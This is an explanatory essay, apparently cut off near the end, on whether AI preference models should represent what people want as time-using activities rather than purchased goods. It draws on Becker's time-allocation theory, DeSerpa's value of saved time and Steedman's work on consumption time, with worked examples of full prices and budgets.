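# Should AI preference models treat human goods as time-consuming activities?

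## Two ways for a machine to describe what people want

A preference model is the part of an AI system that represents what a person wants, so that the system can predict or serve that person's choices. A film service uses one to rank titles for a subscriber, and chatbot developers train one to score the chatbot's answers. The builder of such a model can describe people as wanting goods, such as films, meals or bottles of wine, or as wanting to do activities that use those goods and take time as well as money. Both descriptions often fit the same records of behaviour, but they can lead a system to give different advice.

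The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person rates X above Y. A utility function represents a ranking of such preferences by giving higher numbers to preferred options. Suppose Ana prefers a film to a novel and a novel to a walk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 300, 20 and 1, because only the order matters. Richer utility functions, which economists derive from choices between gambles, also represent how much more she likes one option than another. Utility once meant pleasure, but Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Since then, economists have mostly used the word for a numerical representation of preferences.

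Revealed preference is the practice of inferring how a person ranks options from what they choose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preferences as choices, without reference to the mind. Economists have largely not adopted that definition, but they still infer preferences from choices, and AI researchers have taken up the practice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that many papers on recommender systems treat the task as showing people the items they will most likely engage with, presuming that these are the items people find most rewarding.

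The choices come from three main sources. Recommenders use clicks and purchases. *IncVNM* (2026), for example, treats the order in which a shopper clicks on products as a ranking of them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from behaviour over time, a "reward" function under which that behaviour would make sense. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) does this with travel surveys from Singapore. For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better.

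People do not choose with perfect consistency, so the usual models predict probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard one for comparisons of answers, each option $y$ has a hidden score $r(y)$, and the chance that a person picks $y$ over $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option about a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions. The scores therefore have no natural zero. A thousand comparisons between films can show which film Ana likes best, but not whether she would have been better off going to bed,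 unless going to bed was one of the options.

Options usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice alone also doesn't show which difference caused it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that small classes had something to do with it, but a standard Bradley–Terry model has no built-in reason to prefer that explanation to the fact that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. Films differ in length as well as genre, so someone who chooses the ninety-minute comedy over the three-hour epic may like comedies or may have to get up early the next day.

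The alarm belongs with the constraints, the other half of any theory of choice. A budget constraint is the limit that income and prices place on what somebody can buy. In the traditional theory, as Becker (1965) writes it in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, a household maximises $U(y_1, \ldots, y_n)$, a utility function over quantities of purchased goods, subject to $\sum p_i y_i = I$, which means that total spending on those goods equals income. According to *Transport and time use*, economists wrote utility as a function of consumption alone until the middle of the twentieth century, so money was the only constraint they needed.

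### One evening, described twice

Ana is free from seven until ten and has 25 euros to spend. She rents a film for 5 euros and orders a takeaway for 18, and a friend comes over.

The evening can be described as a basket of one film rental and one takeaway, with 2 euros left. A goods model describes it this way. Such a model assigns value to quantities of goods or items, and limits the person by money or by nothing. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) gives a clear example. Its model learns customers' preferences over categories of wine, defined by region, grape and price tier, to predict which new categories each customer will buy. It treats a bottle for a wedding and a bottle for an ordinary Tuesday as the same item if those three attributes match.

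Social media feeds rank posts in a similar way, though posts have no price. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that X's published feed code predicts fifteen kinds of response to each post, including likes, replies, blocks and time spent looking at the post, and combines them into one score. The code therefore uses time as another sign of interest rather than as a limited resource for the user.

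Described as a schedule, the same evening is two hours of watching and forty minutes of eating with a friend, with twenty minutes left. An activity model is a preference model that values what the person does, with goods, hours and attention as inputs. A stripped-down version already exists. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, divide a day of 1,440 minutes among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. They represent a person's utility as

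$$U = \sum_j w_j \ln h_j, \qquad \sum_j h_j = 1440$$

where $h_j$ is the minutes in activity $j$ and $w_j$ is a weight that depends on traits such as age, education and earnings. The logarithm makes each extra minute of an activity worth less than the one before. The best schedule under this formula gives each activity a share of the day equal to its share of the total weight.

Qi and colleagues fitted the weights to diaries from 4,307 Americans, who averaged 247 minutes a day of work, 266 of leisure, 578 of sleep and personal care and 349 of other things. They then compared these weights with ones fitted to language models' choices for the same kinds of people. Their study is a useful demonstration that such a model can be estimated, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is true, because weights in the proportions 247, 266, 578 and 349 would reproduce those averages whatever the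 respondents cared about. People may spend the most minutes on sleep and personal care because they love sleep or just because their bodies need it.

If Ana's friend cancels and she watches and eats alone, her basket of goods stays the same, but her schedule loses the time with her friend, which may have been the point of the evening. If the price of a rental drops to 1 euro, she has 6 euros left after one film and the takeaway, so her budget allows six more films. A goods model can predict that she stops at one only if we assume that her appetite for films falls quickly. A model of her schedule doesn't need that assumption, because a second two-hour film won't fit into the twenty minutes she has left.

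Defenders of the basket approach can define the goods more finely. "Film with a friend" and "film alone" can be separate items, and "second film of the evening" can have its own low value. This works mathematically but is difficult in practice, because every new label needs data that purchases don't supply. A rental record, for example, doesn't show whether the customer watched with a friend.

The activity description also has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that people care about the results they can get with goods. For example, whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether she wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. Economists tried to fix the goods description by adding functions that describe how households turn goods into results. These functions are very hard to determine, and many theorists find it simpler to rank whole states of the world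 instead.

### Three claims inside one question

Someone who says that preference models should treat human goods as time-consuming activities may be asserting any of three things:

1. Time and attention belong among the constraints, next to money.
2. Activities are what people value, and goods matter as means to them.
3. The right measure of a person's benefit is how the time goes while the person lives it.

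Economic theory separates what people value from what limits them. In *On the Goods-Activities Technical Relations in the Time Allocation Theory*, Jara-Díaz traces the history of the utility function separately from that of the constraints. At first, utility depended only on goods. Becker replaced these with "final goods", such as a prepared meal, that households make from purchases and time. In 1971 DeSerpa let both goods and activities give satisfaction directly, and in 1972 Evans kept only the time in each activity. Meanwhile, the constraints grew from money to money and hours, and then to include technical limits such as the minimum time an activity takes. A theorist can add constraints without changing the utility function.

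A subscriber to a streaming service pays nothing extra for one more film, so its price cannot explain why she stops watching, but her limited time can. A designer who accepts this could cap recommendations at two hours an evening and still score films as items, exactly as before. Researchers can test whether time limits consumption by looking for behaviour that changes when people's available hours change but prices and incomes do not, as when roadworks lengthen a commute. Becker argued in a Nobel lecture that time becomes more valuable as goods become more abundant, which would make this limit matter more in rich societies.

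If a model leaves out a limit on what people can do, the limit's effects show up as preferences. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers infer travel and activity preferences from behaviour, warn that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare. They also describe a driver who avoids a toll road. The driver may dislike the price, face a school deadline, lack access to a vehicle, lack information or be avoiding congestion, or the GPS record may have a gap. A flexible reward function can treat all six as preferences and still predict the detour well, so accurate prediction of past behaviour is poor evidence of which limits affected the choice.

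The claim that people value activities in themselves can hold where time is plentiful. A retired man with long free days and a small pension may care about cooking for friends and not at all about owning fish, and what stops him is the price of the fish. One could test the claim by holding goods and hours fixed and seeing whether people care what they do with them. Travel comes close to a natural test. *Beyond transport time* (Jara-Diaz and Rosales-Salas, 2017), a review of time-use models from across the disciplines, explains that the value of a shorter trip has two components: how pleasant or unpleasant the travel is, and what else the person could do with the time. If a commuter would pay 6 euros to escape half an hour on a crowded bus, perhaps 2 of them are for escaping the crowd and 4 for the half-hour at home. Only the 2 euros support the claim, since scarcity of time alone would explain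 the other 4.

Diaries of how people spend their days help here. Economists can use them to estimate both how households turn goods and time into results and how people divide their hours, but what the data should contain depends on the theory behind the estimate (Pollak 1999).

The claim about benefit differs in kind because it is partly ethical. A goods model might predict every rental Ana ever makes even if her evenings are dreary. Someone could also accept the activity model in full and still hold that Ana is well off whenever she gets the schedule she would choose. Psychologists distinguish experienced utility, which is how good or bad a stretch of time feels as a person lives it, from decision utility, which is the value implied by the person's choices. The relevant evidence, people's reports of how their time felt, can show how much feelings and choices differ, but it cannot settle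 which ought to count.

Recommender research mostly infers what people want from their choices. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes the dominant evaluation method as treating users' behaviour, including clicks, as the ground truth for their satisfaction. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) identify the usual justification, which is that the system estimates preferences and that satisfying preferences makes people better off. They argue that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a note from the Center for Human-Compatible AI on an article by Jonathan Stray and colleagues, reports their view that observing choices cannot reveal what people want or what is best for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that people construct preferences from reasons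 and values that a single number may not capture. Modelling activities instead of goods does not answer this objection, because a utility function over schedules still assigns each schedule a single number.

The relevant evidence is spread across several fields. Economists worked out how hours and money combine. Transport researchers estimated what people would give up for an hour, because judging whether a new road is worth building requires putting a money value on saved travel time. Psychologists found ways to record how people feel during the day, and recommender researchers build the systems that would use these findings. Jara-Diaz and Rosales-Salas call the lack of integration across disciplines a major limitation of time-use modelling, and no single school of thought supports all three claims. Some work combines two of them. *A Mechanism for Optimizing Media Recommender Systems* (McFadden,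 2024) models consumers who can take in media only at a limited rate, and follows Evans in deriving utility from activities. But it relies on machine learning and other indicators of preference for the value of each item to the consumer.

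## How goods and hours combine into an activity with a price

The full price of an activity is its money cost plus the value of the time it takes. Seeing a play takes an evening and dinner takes an hour or two, and people could often have used that time to earn money. In the early 1960s, economists usually took the cost of an evening at the theatre to be the price of the ticket, although they already counted the wages students give up as a major cost of education. Becker proposed the same accounting for everything else people do outside work.

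### The household as a small factory

The traditional problem has a single budget constraint, and purchased goods enter the utility function directly, so it does not distinguish buying a chicken from eating a roast dinner.

Becker put a step between the two. Households combine goods with their own time to produce the things they want:

$$Z_i = f_i(x_i, T_i)$$

$Z_i$ is the amount of activity $i$, $x_i$ is the goods that go into it and $T_i$ is the time. The function $f_i$ gives the amount of the activity that those inputs produce. For seeing a play, the inputs are actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's time. For sleeping, they are a bed, a house and time, and Becker tentatively added pills. A durable good such as a bed counts only for the service it provides, so one night's sleep uses one night of the bed. Utility depends on the activities, $U(Z_1, \ldots, Z_m)$, so an unused theatre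 ticket adds nothing to it.

Economists call this household production. Margaret Reid published a textbook on home production in 1934, and Becker borrowed it from the University of Chicago library in 1956, according to Heckman (2014) in *Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker*. But economists began to model households this way formally only with Becker's paper.

The functions $f_i$ make up the household technology, meaning the amounts of goods and time a person needs for each activity. People with identical tastes can have different technologies. An experienced cook may need half an hour to make dinner, while a beginner needs two hours with the same groceries. If the beginner orders in more often, a preference model without a household technology will attribute the difference to taste.

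### One budget for money and hours

The household faces a limit on money and a limit on time:

$$\sum_i p_i x_i = V + wT_w \qquad\qquad \sum_i T_i = T - T_w$$

In the money constraint, spending on goods equals earnings plus other income. Here $p_i$ is the price of the goods for activity $i$, $w$ is the hourly wage, $T_w$ is hours of paid work, and $V$ is income from sources other than work, such as a pension or rent. In the time constraint, $T$ is total hours, and the hours spent on all the activities add up to $T - T_w$.

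Someone who can choose their working hours can turn one resource into the other. An hour less of television allows an hour more of work, which brings in $w$ dollars for goods. Becker therefore solved the time constraint for $T_w$, substituted the result into the money constraint and rearranged:

$$\sum_i p_i x_i + w\sum_i T_i = V + wT$$

The right-hand side is full income, the money the household would have if it sold all its hours. The left-hand side shows how the household spends full income, partly on goods and partly on hours it keeps instead of selling. In the lecture slides *Gary Becker's "A Theory of the Allocation of Time"*, Lewbel (2015) calls the merger into one constraint the key insight of the theory.

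Suppose a nurse earns \$30 an hour and receives \$100 a week from other sources. If she worked all 168 hours of the week, she would have \$5,140, which is her full income. If she works 40 hours, she has \$1,300 to spend on goods, so her bank statement covers only about a quarter of her full income. The other \$3,840 is the wages she forgoes by keeping 128 hours for sleep, meals and everything else.

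To get a price for each activity, Becker first assumed fixed recipes. One unit of activity $i$ takes $b_i$ units of goods and $t_i$ hours, so $x_i = b_iZ_i$ and $T_i = t_iZ_i$. Substituting these into the merged constraint gives

$$\sum_i (p_i b_i + w t_i)\,Z_i = V + wT$$

The expression in brackets is the full price of one unit of activity $i$, which is the cost of its goods plus the cost of its hours. The household's problem now has the same form as ordinary shopping, with one budget and a list of prices, so economists can apply the tools they already had.

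If the nurse buys a \$40 ticket for a three-hour play, she pays a full price of \$130. A free performance in the park still costs her \$90 in time. Becker made the same point about bread that a government gives away in limited quantities. The queue outside the bakery grows until the wait discourages as many people as the old price did. Counting the wait, the bread now costs low earners less than before and high earners more.

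### Two ways to get dinner

Hawkins and Nurul Habib (2026) use food to explain the theory's central trade-off in *A Framework for Transportation and Land Use Integration*, which applies the theory to households in Toronto. A household can cook from scratch, buy processed food or buy a prepared meal, and the options that cost more generally take less time. For example, a home-cooked dinner might need \$12 of groceries, an hour of cooking and half an hour of eating, while a delivered one might cost \$35 and take only the half-hour of eating.

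| | Cooked at home | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Money | \$12 | \$35 |
| Time | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Full price at \$15 an hour | \$34.50 | \$42.50 |
| Full price at \$23 an hour | \$46.50 | \$46.50 |
| Full price at \$30 an hour | \$57.00 | \$50.00 |

Delivery costs \$23 more than cooking and saves one hour, so the person should order in if an hour is worth more than \$23 to her and cook if it is worth less.

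A goods model compares only the \$12 and the \$35. If the meals are equally good, it predicts that everybody cooks. When someone on \$30 an hour orders in, the modeller can fit her choice only by giving the delivered meal at least \$23 of extra value, as though she preferred the restaurant's food. If she then loses her job and starts cooking, the modeller has to give her new tastes in the goods model, but only has to change the value of her time in the full-price calculation. Becker gave the example of unemployed workers, whose time costs them less in lost wages, which gives them a reason to go fishing and watch television.

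She will also seem oddly indifferent to food prices. Suppose groceries become 50% more expensive, so the ingredients cost \$18. With her time valued at \$30 an hour, the full price of the home-cooked dinner rises from \$57 to \$63, or about 11%. If she hardly reacts, a modeller who sees only grocery prices may conclude that she is devoted to home cooking.

The example assumes that the meals are equally good and that cooking has no value in itself. Someone who enjoys the hour at the stove gives up less by cooking than the table implies. Pollak (2011), in *Allocating Time*, notes that economists in this tradition typically made the second assumption, treating people as indifferent between paid work, cooking and cleaning. Pollak finds this strange, because labour economists had known since Adam Smith that some jobs pay more because they are unpleasant.

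The assumption that she can trade hours for wages is the weakest of the three. A salaried employee usually can't sell the hour between six and seven in the evening, so her value of time, the money she would give up for one more hour, may be far from her wage. Becker estimated, with many assumptions, that commuters valued their time at about 40% of their average hourly earnings, but he could not tell whether the figure was real or came from errors in those assumptions. If the same percentage applied to dinner, someone on \$30 an hour would value her time at \$12 and cook. She would need to earn \$57.50 an hour before delivery became the better choice.

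Becker knew that a single price for time was a simplification. Lewbel's slides quote him calling the case of one fixed wage "special and unlikely", although it is now the standard assumption. His more general model lets the price of an hour depend on when it occurs. He took an example from an advertisement for the liner *United States*, whose five-day crossing to Europe always included a weekend. This saved businessmen's time because many firms were closed at weekends.

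### What a higher wage changes

An activity's time intensity is the amount of time it uses per dollar of goods. The home-cooked dinner takes seven and a half minutes per dollar, and the delivered one takes less than a minute. Becker thought that reading a book, having a haircut and commuting were more time-intensive than eating dinner, going to a nightclub or sending children to a private summer camp. His grouping doesn't match the usual division between leisure and other activities, since it puts haircuts alongside reading.

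A higher wage raises the full price of every activity that takes time, and of time-intensive activities most. When the wage doubles from \$15 to \$30, the home-cooked dinner becomes 65% more expensive and the delivered one 18% more expensive. A raise also makes people richer, and richer people want more of most things, including time-intensive ones. To isolate the effect of the price of time, Becker considered a compensated wage rise, in which other income falls by just enough that the household can still afford the same activities as before.

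Suppose a man works 40 hours a week at \$15 an hour and receives \$700 a week from a trust. His wage then doubles while the trust cuts its payment to \$100. If he works the same hours, his weekly income is still \$1,300, so he can carry on exactly as before. But each time he orders dinner instead of cooking it, he pays \$23 more and gains an hour that he can sell for \$30, which leaves him \$7 ahead. At the old wage he would have lost \$8. Becker predicts that people in this position will move from time-intensive activities to goods-intensive ones and work longer hours. After a raise without the cut in other income, hours of work could go up or down under the theory.

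People can make this move by changing what they do or how they do it. The man might read less and go to more nightclubs, or he might eat the same number of dinners but cook fewer of them. Becker used the same reasoning to explain why Americans had a reputation for wasting food while being careful with their time, and for cooking steaks and chops instead of stews. He thought high wages and cheap goods could explain much of this without assuming a peculiar national temperament. He also expected the prediction to hold for people who act on impulse or habit, without calculating.

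Becker did little systematic testing, and for decades nobody measured which activities were time-intensive. Gronau and Hamermesh (2003), in *Time Vs. Goods*, produced the first full accounts by matching spending surveys with time diaries for married couples in the United States and Israel. Health was the most goods-intensive activity in both countries. Eating, including the shopping, cooking and washing up, was also relatively goods-intensive. Leisure was the most time-intensive activity apart from sleep, to which they assigned no goods.

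Gronau and Hamermesh also compared couples by the husband's education, which tends to go with higher earnings. In the most educated American group, households used 78% more goods per hour than in the least educated group. Buying more goods accounted for 94% of the difference and spending less time for only 6%, so the result fits Becker's prediction less well than it first appears to. Childcare fits even less well. Becker had suggested that mothers with valuable time would turn to nurseries, camps and babysitters, but in the data, more educated parents spent both more money and more hours on their children.

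Hamermesh and Biddle's *Taking Time Use Seriously* (2018) came closer to a real test because it separated wages from other household income. It examined sleep and television, two time-intensive activities that fill more than ten hours of the average day. Among married Americans, workers with higher wages slept less and watched less television, as Becker predicted. In a much smaller French sample, the wage effects were statistically insignificant.

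Hamermesh and Biddle's most awkward finding concerns people without jobs, who lose no wages by sleeping or watching television. Non-working Americans with household incomes one standard deviation above the mean slept 20 minutes less a day and watched 28 minutes less television than those one standard deviation below it. A single budget with a wage as the price of time cannot explain this. Hamermesh and Biddle argue that extra money makes time scarcer relative to goods, even for people who don't work for pay, and so encourages activities that use more goods. They also had to drop the assumption that each activity uses goods and time in fixed proportions and let people substitute one for the other, as Becker did later in his paper. The evidence supports the idea that time has a price better than it supports using the wage as that price.

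### Lancaster's characteristics

A year after Becker's paper, the economist Kelvin Lancaster also proposed replacing goods in the utility function, in his case with their characteristics. In his theory, people buy a dinner for its nourishment and flavour, for example, and choose between dinners according to how much of each they get for their money.

Heckman points out that the two theories are very similar, with Lancaster's characteristics corresponding to Becker's activities. He says they differ formally in that one good can supply several characteristics at once in Lancaster's theory, while Becker assigned each good to a single activity. This favours Lancaster, since a dinner can be both nourishing and delicious. Becker acknowledged the problem in a footnote and assumed that one could divide any shared costs among the activities.

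But Lancaster left time out. If the two dinners have identical characteristics, his theory predicts that people will choose the \$12 one at every wage. A modeller could add "convenience" to the list of characteristics and give the delivered meal more of it. But the value of convenience would then have to rise with each person's wage and fall on days off, so it would be standing in for the price of time.

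Many recommenders resemble Lancaster's theory, which treats goods as bundles of characteristics. Adding more detail about items does not turn a goods model into an activity model. For example, if the wine model's designers added sweetness, vintage and alcohol content to its categories, they still would not know what occasion a customer was buying the bottle for.

### What later economists kept

Pollak wrote that virtually all economists still view household time allocation through Becker's basic framework. Chiappori and Lewbel (2015), in *Gary Becker's A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, credit it with bringing the demand for goods, the supply of labour and the use of time into one theory. Heckman lists applications to health, education, children, transport and even leisure on the job, and adds that Becker's paper encouraged the collection of data on how people spend their time.

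Heckman also answers an objection that many scholars raised when the paper appeared. If an hour has the same price in every use, economists can group all hours outside work as "leisure" and predict working hours just as well. Heckman accepts the algebra but replies that hours often have different prices, as overtime and night pay show. He adds that Becker's theory could accommodate both labor-saving appliances and higher wages for women as rival explanations of why more married women took paid jobs. The objection has little force against an activity model in an AI system anyway, because an assistant choosing between two dinners needs to know what each one requires, and a total for leisure doesn't include that information.

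Other parts of the theory have needed more revision. Becker's paper gives a single paragraph to the division of labour within families, and it gives each household one utility function, as if a couple were one person. It should then make no difference which partner receives a given sum of money, but Robert Pollak reports that this prediction consistently fails in the data. Chiappori and Lewbel show how to extend Becker's framework to households whose members have their own preferences. Pollak and Michael Wachter also objected in 1975 that the theory gives no value to the time spent producing something, even when parents spend it raising their children.

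Pollak also shows that the traditional theory is a special case of Becker's. If activities take no time and one unit of a good produces one unit of an activity, the utility function over activities becomes a utility function over goods. So without further assumptions about technology or tastes, Becker's theory puts no new restrictions on what people will buy. Its extra predictive power has to come from information about household technology, such as how long a particular person takes to cook.

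In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied how much ChatGPT had improved household technology, using browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. To separate ChatGPT's effect from existing differences between households that adopt it and those that don't, they used variation in how much each household had relied in 2021 on websites whose work a chatbot could do. They estimate that adoption raised leisure browsing about four and a half times over but did not change the time spent on productive tasks, such as studying and looking for jobs.

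The records show how many minutes people spent but not how much they got done. Blank and colleagues therefore used a model of how households divide their time to infer output, and concluded that adopters became 76% to 176% more efficient at productive online tasks. Those figures depend on the model as well as the records, which leave out phones, so a task that moved from laptop to phone would disappear from the data.

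## What limits an activity: hours, minimum durations and attention

In his simplest version of full price, Becker values every hour at the wage, but most people can't choose which hours they work for pay, and some hours are more useful to them than others.

Nisticò (2010), in *Production of (Pleasant) Time by Means of (Unpleasant) Time*, imagines a Mrs Smith who can easily choose between a concert and a film next Saturday but can hardly choose more culture and less work this week, because her job and family ties fix most of her timetable. She could look for a job with more flexible hours, but the search takes time now and would help only later, if at all. Until then, an extra free evening could be worth much less per hour to her than her wage if money is tight, or much more if she rarely gets one.

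She cannot store hours either. If a cancelled meeting frees an hour on Tuesday morning, she has to use it then, whereas she could save a spare \$30 until the weekend. Hours also differ in what people can do with them. *The Value of Time*, a study of the demand for air travel, suggests that daytime may be better for a business visit and night-time for a visit to friends, or winter for Florida and summer for Yellowstone.

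Some activities also have a minimum length. Mrs Smith can spend ten minutes or two hours in a park, but a haircut is useful to her only if it is finished.

### The value of saving an hour

In 1971 the economist Allan DeSerpa built minimum lengths into the theory, and the result was a formula that transport economists still use. According to Jara-Díaz, DeSerpa was the first to write down an explicit constraint of this kind:

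$$T_i \ge a_i X_i$$

$X_i$ is the amount of goods a person consumes in activity $i$, $T_i$ is the time spent on it, and $a_i$ is the minimum time each unit of goods requires. Becker's version combines goods and time in fixed proportions, so a dinner takes a set amount of time. DeSerpa's version sets only a minimum, so people can linger over dinner but can't rush it.

A person now chooses goods and hours to maximise $U(X, T)$, which depends on both, within three limits:

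$$
\begin{aligned}
wT_w - \sum_i p_i X_i &\ge 0 && (\lambda)\\
T - \sum_j T_j &= 0 && (\mu)\\
T_j - a_j X_j &\ge 0 && (\kappa_j)
\end{aligned}
$$

Under these limits, spending can't exceed earnings, the hours spent on work and everything else must add up to the hours in the period, and each activity must get at least its minimum time. The Greek letter beside each limit is its Lagrange multiplier, which is the extra utility the person would get if that limit eased by one unit. So $\lambda$ is the utility of one more dollar, $\mu$ the utility of one more hour, and $\kappa_j$ the utility of lowering activity $j$'s minimum by one hour.

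Suppose the person adds a little time to activity $k$. This changes her utility directly, by $\partial U/\partial T_k$ per hour. It also uses up time, at a cost of $\mu$ per hour, and gives her some slack on the activity's minimum, which is worth $\kappa_k$. If she already has the best possible schedule, these effects must cancel out:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial T_k} - \mu + \kappa_k = 0$$

Rearranging this and dividing by $\lambda$, which converts utility into dollars, gives DeSerpa's result:

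$$\frac{\kappa_k}{\lambda} = \frac{\mu}{\lambda} - \frac{\partial U/\partial T_k}{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side is the value of saving an hour in activity $k$. It equals the value of an hour as a resource, $\mu/\lambda$, minus the money value of spending that hour in the activity.

Suppose an hour is worth \$30 to a commuter as a resource, and the unpleasantness of driving is equivalent to losing another \$5 an hour. Saving an hour of driving is then worth \$35 to her. If she took the train and her enjoyment of reading on it was worth \$10 an hour, saving an hour of that journey would be worth only \$20. Her wage and the value of an hour as a resource are the same in both cases. A preference model that used one price for her time would overvalue shortening the train journey or undervalue shortening the drive.

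Under the formula, saving time is worth nothing in activities that people prolong by choice. DeSerpa defined leisure as these activities, which get more time than they strictly need. If someone stays in a café long after finishing her coffee, the minimum duration isn't limiting her, so $\kappa_k$ is zero. Since she could leave whenever she liked, her last few minutes there must be worth as much to her as the same minutes anywhere else. An assistant that priced her three-hour afternoon at \$30 an hour would count a \$90 cost and might look for ways to trim it, although she is spending the time as she wants.

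Applying the same reasoning to paid work shows when the wage is the right price. For someone who chooses her own hours, the simple version of the theory gives

$$\frac{\mu}{\lambda} = w + \frac{\partial U/\partial T_w}{\lambda}$$

A nurse who earns \$30 an hour and would pay \$8 to remove the unpleasantness of the last hour of her shift therefore values an hour as a resource at \$22. Her wage would equal that value only if the last hour were neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If her employer sets her hours, the equation doesn't apply, and $\mu/\lambda$ depends on how short she is of time and money.

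Recommender research could make more use of this. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* subtracts travel time from the benefit of an outing, which most recommenders don't do. But its simulation gives each traveller a single value of time, which depends on income, and gives the trip no benefit of its own. For any one traveller, half an hour along the coast therefore reduces the benefit of the outing by as much as half an hour in a traffic jam.

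### Goods that need hours, and hours that need goods

Under DeSerpa's constraint, using goods takes time. Jara-Díaz points out that activities also require goods, so a complete model needs both kinds of limit. For example, watching three rented films takes about six hours, and a six-hour party requires a certain amount of food. A recommender that checked only the time limit might suggest that Ana host a party on Saturday when she has no food to serve.

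If we include the goods that activities need, DeSerpa's formula gains a term for the consumption a person saves by cutting an activity short. Suppose the commuter's car burns \$4 of petrol an hour, and petrol is useful to her only for driving. Saving an hour of driving is then worth \$39 to her instead of \$35. Jara-Díaz doesn't settle how large this term usually is, but it presumably matters more for driving than for walking.

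In 1972 Alan Evans went further and made utility depend only on the time in each activity, $U(T_1, \ldots, T_n)$. Goods appear only in the budget, which uses a table of how much of each good an hour of each activity requires. Suppose an hour of films at home costs \$2.50 in rentals, an hour in restaurants costs \$20, and an hour of work earns \$30, which counts as a negative cost. Twenty hours of films and five in restaurants then cost \$150, or five hours of work. Evans also let activities depend on each other, so a model could, for example, require at least fifteen minutes of travel for every hour at the gym.

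Jara-Díaz calls Evans's step revolutionary and thinks economists haven't recognised it enough. It comes closest to the claim that activities are what people value. But as Jara-Díaz also points out, it wrongly assumes that the goods people use make no difference to how much they enjoy an hour, so an hour of cycling is worth the same on a good bicycle as on one with a bent wheel. Evans's defenders could list "cycling on a good bicycle" as a separate activity, but then, like the defenders of goods models, they would need new data for every new label. Jara-Díaz instead keeps both goods and time in the utility function, which seems more practical for a preference model.

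All these models add up hours over a period and leave out the order in which things happen. They therefore count twelve ten-minute gaps the same as a free evening of two hours. Few people would enjoy a film split into ten-minute parts between meetings, so a system that plans real days must also take into account how long each stretch of free time lasts.

### Why nobody can have more of everything

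Economists usually assume that people prefer more to less, so everyone should prefer a basket that contains more of every good than another, whatever their tastes. This assumption is awkward because consumption takes time and everyone has exactly 168 hours a week. Ian Steedman built a theory around this fact in *Consumption Takes Time* (2001).

Suppose a woman has 40 hours a week left after work, sleep and chores, and spends them all on two-hour films and eight-hour books. Twelve films and two books take exactly 40 hours. Thirteen films and three books would take 50, so she can't get through them however rich she is. She can have more films only by reading less. Ten films and one book would take 28 hours, and she would have to do something with the other twelve, even if that meant staring at the wall. If we write $r_i$ for the amount of good $i$ she gets through in an hour, her consumption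 $x_i$ has to satisfy

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i}{r_i} = 40$$

Once her hours are full, she can't fit more of everything into her week. She could still buy the thirteenth film and the third book, but without time to watch or read them, she would get only whatever satisfaction comes from owning them.

Fellner and Seidl (2012), in *The Relative Importance of Time and Money for Consumer Behavior and Prosperity*, distinguish three situations. In relative time scarcity, the consumer runs out of hours and has money to spare, so a raise won't necessarily make her better off. In relative satiation, her income just covers the way she would most like to spend her time. In relative money scarcity, she can't afford the schedule she wants and has to settle for another. They argue that standard theory deals only with relative money scarcity, which is also the only situation in which their model predicts that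 people switch from one good to another when relative prices change.

People can spend more on an activity without giving it more time by choosing higher quality. A richer drinker can buy a better bottle and finish it in the same evening. *Satiated Consumers* (Fellner and Seidl, 2015) models people who choose the quality of products as well as their quantity and the time they spend on them. Consumers in the model still reach satiation under some conditions, but how many real people meet those conditions is a separate question. The highly educated American households in Gronau and Hamermesh's data, who use far more goods per hour, don't seem to have run out of uses for money. Steedman's point is secure for quantities of things that take time, but much weaker as a claim that well-off people have no use for more money.

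If hours are the final limit, the accounts could also be kept in hours. Becker converts time into money, whereas Nisticò converts the price of goods into the working time needed to earn it. For someone who earns \$30 an hour, a \$40 theatre ticket takes 80 minutes of work. With 40 minutes of unpleasant travel, the total is two unpleasant hours for three pleasant ones, a return of 50%. This treats all work as unpleasant, although Nisticò also gives a version that doesn't. The conversion still relies on a wage, so it's hard to see how it would apply to a pensioner.

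Steedman (2007) argues in *What Shall I do?* that people ask themselves what to do more often than what to buy, and that what to do is the deeper question. This may be Steedman's most useful suggestion for designing a preference model. A system built around hours always has to compare a film with whatever else would fill the evening, including sleep, whereas a system built around purchases can recommend nothing only by failing to make a sale.

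### When attention runs out before the hours do

Mrs Smith has two and a half hours in a museum before she picks up her children from basketball. After an hour of looking carefully at the art, she is tired and has stopped enjoying it. She could cross the road to the shops, or have a coffee in the museum café and go back in when she feels refreshed.

Nisticò uses this story to illustrate a law that Hermann Heinrich Gossen proposed in 1854, that a pleasure fades the longer we continue it without a break. But Mrs Smith's trouble could equally be a shortage of attention. She still has ninety minutes and a valid ticket, but she can't look at another painting properly, and a coffee restores some of her capacity to do so.

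Attention is the limited capacity to take things in and act on them. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is abundant. A model that counts only hours can easily leave this out, because it treats reading forty short messages the same as reading one long letter if each takes half an hour.

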